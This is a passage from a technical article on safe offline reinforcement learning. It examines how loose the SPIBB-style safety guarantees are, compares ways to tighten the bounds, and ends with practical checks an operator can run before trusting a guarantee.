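| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

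With a million steps, or 8,000 per state-action pair on average, the Hoeffding version achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement. Halving the allowed loss from 8 to 4 lowered its result from 32.1 to 30.9. The repaired method can tighten its guarantee only by staying closer to the baseline, which limits its improvement.

DUIPI's guarantee reached the baseline's return at 100,000 steps and was well above it at 500,000. DUIPI achieves this by adding variances instead of worst cases, which lets independent errors partly cancel. But the guarantee is approximate, because DUIPI treats the effect of errors as linear, ignores correlations between them and assumes that action values are normally distributed.

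The settings allowed each guarantee to fail in 1% of runs, but none failed in any run. Scholl and colleagues take this as a sign that the bounds may be too loose. The test also used overlapping returns from one long trajectory, which their theorem doesn't allow.

### Tighter statistics

Variance-based bounds help when an action's returns vary little. The following comparison of Scholl and colleagues' two error functions uses a standard deviation of a tenth of the range of possible returns, 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05.

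| Records of the action | Hoeffding error | Variance-based error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.041 | 0.013 |

With 100 records, the variance-based error is larger because the formula adds a term for possible error in the variance estimate. The method also requires a known limit on the returns. The method made no significant difference in the experiments where Scholl and colleagues tuned the settings for performance.

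*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes the 2^|S| term by splitting each transition into a series of steps with two outcomes. Suppose an action leads to three states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first step leads to the first state with probability 0.5. Otherwise, a second step leads to the second state with probability 0.6 or the third with probability 0.4. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the original three. Each step has only two outcomes, so the proof has to cover 4 sets of next states instead of 2^|S|.

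The extra steps add states, so the union bound has more terms, but the logarithm still falls from 25.6 to 14.3 in the example because it is now log(8|S|²|A|²/δ). The count falls from 33 million to 18.3 million, and it grows with the logarithm of the number of states rather than in proportion to it. The transformation is used only in the proof, so the operator can run SPIBB unchanged.

Wienhöft and colleagues then replace the general inequality with a Bayesian interval. They start from a uniform prior on each two-outcome probability, so the posterior is a beta distribution, whose tails they can calculate exactly. This reduces the count to 13.3 million. The printed theorem omits a factor of 2 that appears in their summary table. Without that factor, the error term in the example would never fall below 40, no matter how long the log is.

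They say the transformation alone saves a factor of 10 for around a hundred states, but their formulas give about 5, or 6 with the Bayesian interval. Even with this saving, each action needs more than 10 million records for a loss of at most 0.1, which they call infeasible in practice. One point in the proof also needs checking, because SPIBB's original argument merges an action with any copied actions that follow it, and a merged action can end in many states even if each step has two outcomes.

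To test whether the tighter formulas help in practice, Wienhöft and colleagues chose a threshold for ordinary SPIBB, calculated the resulting ζ, and found the lower thresholds that give the same ζ under their bounds. They then ran SPIBB 1,000 times with each threshold. On the grid, the version with the Bayesian interval began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data, but its guarantee was just as loose.

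### What other changes would save

The next table applies several changes to the original example, one at a time.

| Change | Records per action | What the operator must accept or know |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 million | – |
| δ of 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 29.8 million | An even chance that the guarantee fails |
| Two-outcome steps | 18.3 million | – |
| At most four next states per action | 14.2 million | A list of the possible transitions |
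| Two-outcome steps and Bayesian interval | 13.3 million | A uniform prior |
| γ of 0.9 instead of 0.95 | 8.2 million | A planning horizon half as long |
| Error term of 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 1.3 million | A loss five times as large |

Giving up nearly all confidence reduces the data required by only 9%, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Increasing ζ reduces it far more, but in the grid a loss of 0.5 would exceed the baseline's return. Lowering γ changes the problem as well as the bound, because the new policy may not account for distant losses that the operator cares about.

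Using known structure can reduce the number of records needed by more than any of these changes, if the structure is real. If the same slip probabilities apply in every cell and direction of the grid, 33 million pooled records are enough for the whole problem, or about 330,000 per pair. In a factored model, each part of the state depends on only a few others, so the operator estimates several small tables instead of one large one.

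In 2025, Engelen and colleagues tested pooling along with a way to remove actions before looking at any data. For each state, they calculate the return the agent can guarantee under the worst random outcomes. They remove any action whose return would be lower than this even under the best outcomes, because no optimal policy takes it. This removal step requires a list of possible transitions but not their probabilities.

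The experiments ran each method with 1,024 random seeds on five problems. Pooling reduced the data requirement by more than a factor of 100 on the grid and on a rock-paper-scissors game against a biased opponent. Removing actions reduced it by about as much on a taxi problem and a Pac-Man maze but had no effect on the other three problems. A more exact version of the removal test took six hours to check one action, which it couldn't remove.

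The guarantees remained very loose. With a threshold of 200 records, the allowed loss ζ was about 2,895 on the taxi problem and 41 on rock-paper-scissors. Raising the threshold to 1,000 reduced the rock-paper-scissors figure to 19. Pooling also made the worst runs worse on some problems, because one wrong estimate then affected many state-action pairs. Engelen and colleagues note that every observed loss stayed within ζ. This is weak evidence of safety, because at discount factors of 0.9 or more, an error term based on 200 records exceeds the largest possible difference between two returns.

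*SNPL* (2025) avoids the problem by calculating lower confidence bounds on how much each candidate policy improves on the baseline, instead of tightening the model-error bound. It corrects these bounds for the search among candidates and returns the baseline if no candidate passes.

### A loose guarantee can accompany a good policy

At a threshold of 10, SPIBB's error term is 181, yet its worst runs on the grid stayed close to the baseline or above it. The theorem must hold for every system with 25 states and 4 actions, including those where all the errors combine in the worst way, which they don't on the grid. Both excellent and terrible policies can satisfy a bound of 181, so it gives no reason to trust or reject a policy.

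Experiments can fill part of this gap, but they depend on knowing the true model. Researchers can draw 100,000 logs from a grid and calculate every policy's exact return, while an operator has only one log from a system that may differ from every benchmark. A threshold of 10 worked for certain grids and baselines, but these results don't show that it will work for a hospital.

Defenders of such bounds can point out that a proof shows which quantities matter. SPIBB's theorem shows why a policy should change only well-recorded actions, and the analysis by Wienhöft and colleagues led to thresholds that worked with less data. Checking a proof can also expose a mistake that experiments miss, such as the false assumption behind Soft-SPIBB. Scholl and colleagues see room for tighter error functions.

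The opposing view is that the theorem doesn't describe the algorithm people run in practice. Galesloot and colleagues call the required counts "prohibitively large" but use thresholds of 3 to 7 in their experiments. At such thresholds, the guarantee is true but vacuous, and calling the method provably safe may lead an operator to skip other tests.

There are strong reasons to use the bounds as a design tool. How well they support deploying a particular policy depends entirely on the calculated ζ, and for most published settings they provide no support.

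### Checks before relying on a guarantee

- Calculate ζ for the actual log and settings, in the same units as the return. Compare it with the largest possible difference between two returns, and compare the guaranteed return with that of a trivial policy. In Wet Chicken, the guarantee of 21.5 sounded useful until one knew that acting at random returns 20.7.
- Work from the theorem, not from a printed sample-size formula. The formula in Engelen and colleagues' paper omits the square on ζ, which makes the count ten times too small at ζ = 0.1. The one in Scholl and colleagues' paper omits the square on V_max, which makes it 20 times too small for their problem.
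- Find out how the threshold was chosen. If someone tuned it for performance, calculate the ζ that goes with it. Then count the states in which at least two actions reach the threshold, because SPIBB can't change the policy anywhere else.
- Look for a smaller V_max, a list of impossible transitions or distributions that several actions share. These facts can save far more data than a lower confidence level, but each needs evidence of its own.
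- Fit the model to the older part of the log and predict the baseline's return in the newer part. A gap too large for chance points to drift, a missing state variable or a wrong reward, none of which the bound covers. A good match is only limited reassurance, because the new policy will visit different states.
- Treat the fitted model as if it were the real system. Generate 1,000 logs of the same size with the baseline, run the whole algorithm on each, and count how often the new policy is worse. If it never is, the failure rate is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence, provided the real system resembles the model. Repeat the test with altered models, especially ones that make rarely recorded actions worse.
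- If ζ is still too large, treat the policy as unproven. Test it on held-out data where runs are short enough for importance weights, or in a few supervised trials where a failure would be cheap. Otherwise, keep the baseline and collect more records of the actions that the new policy would change.
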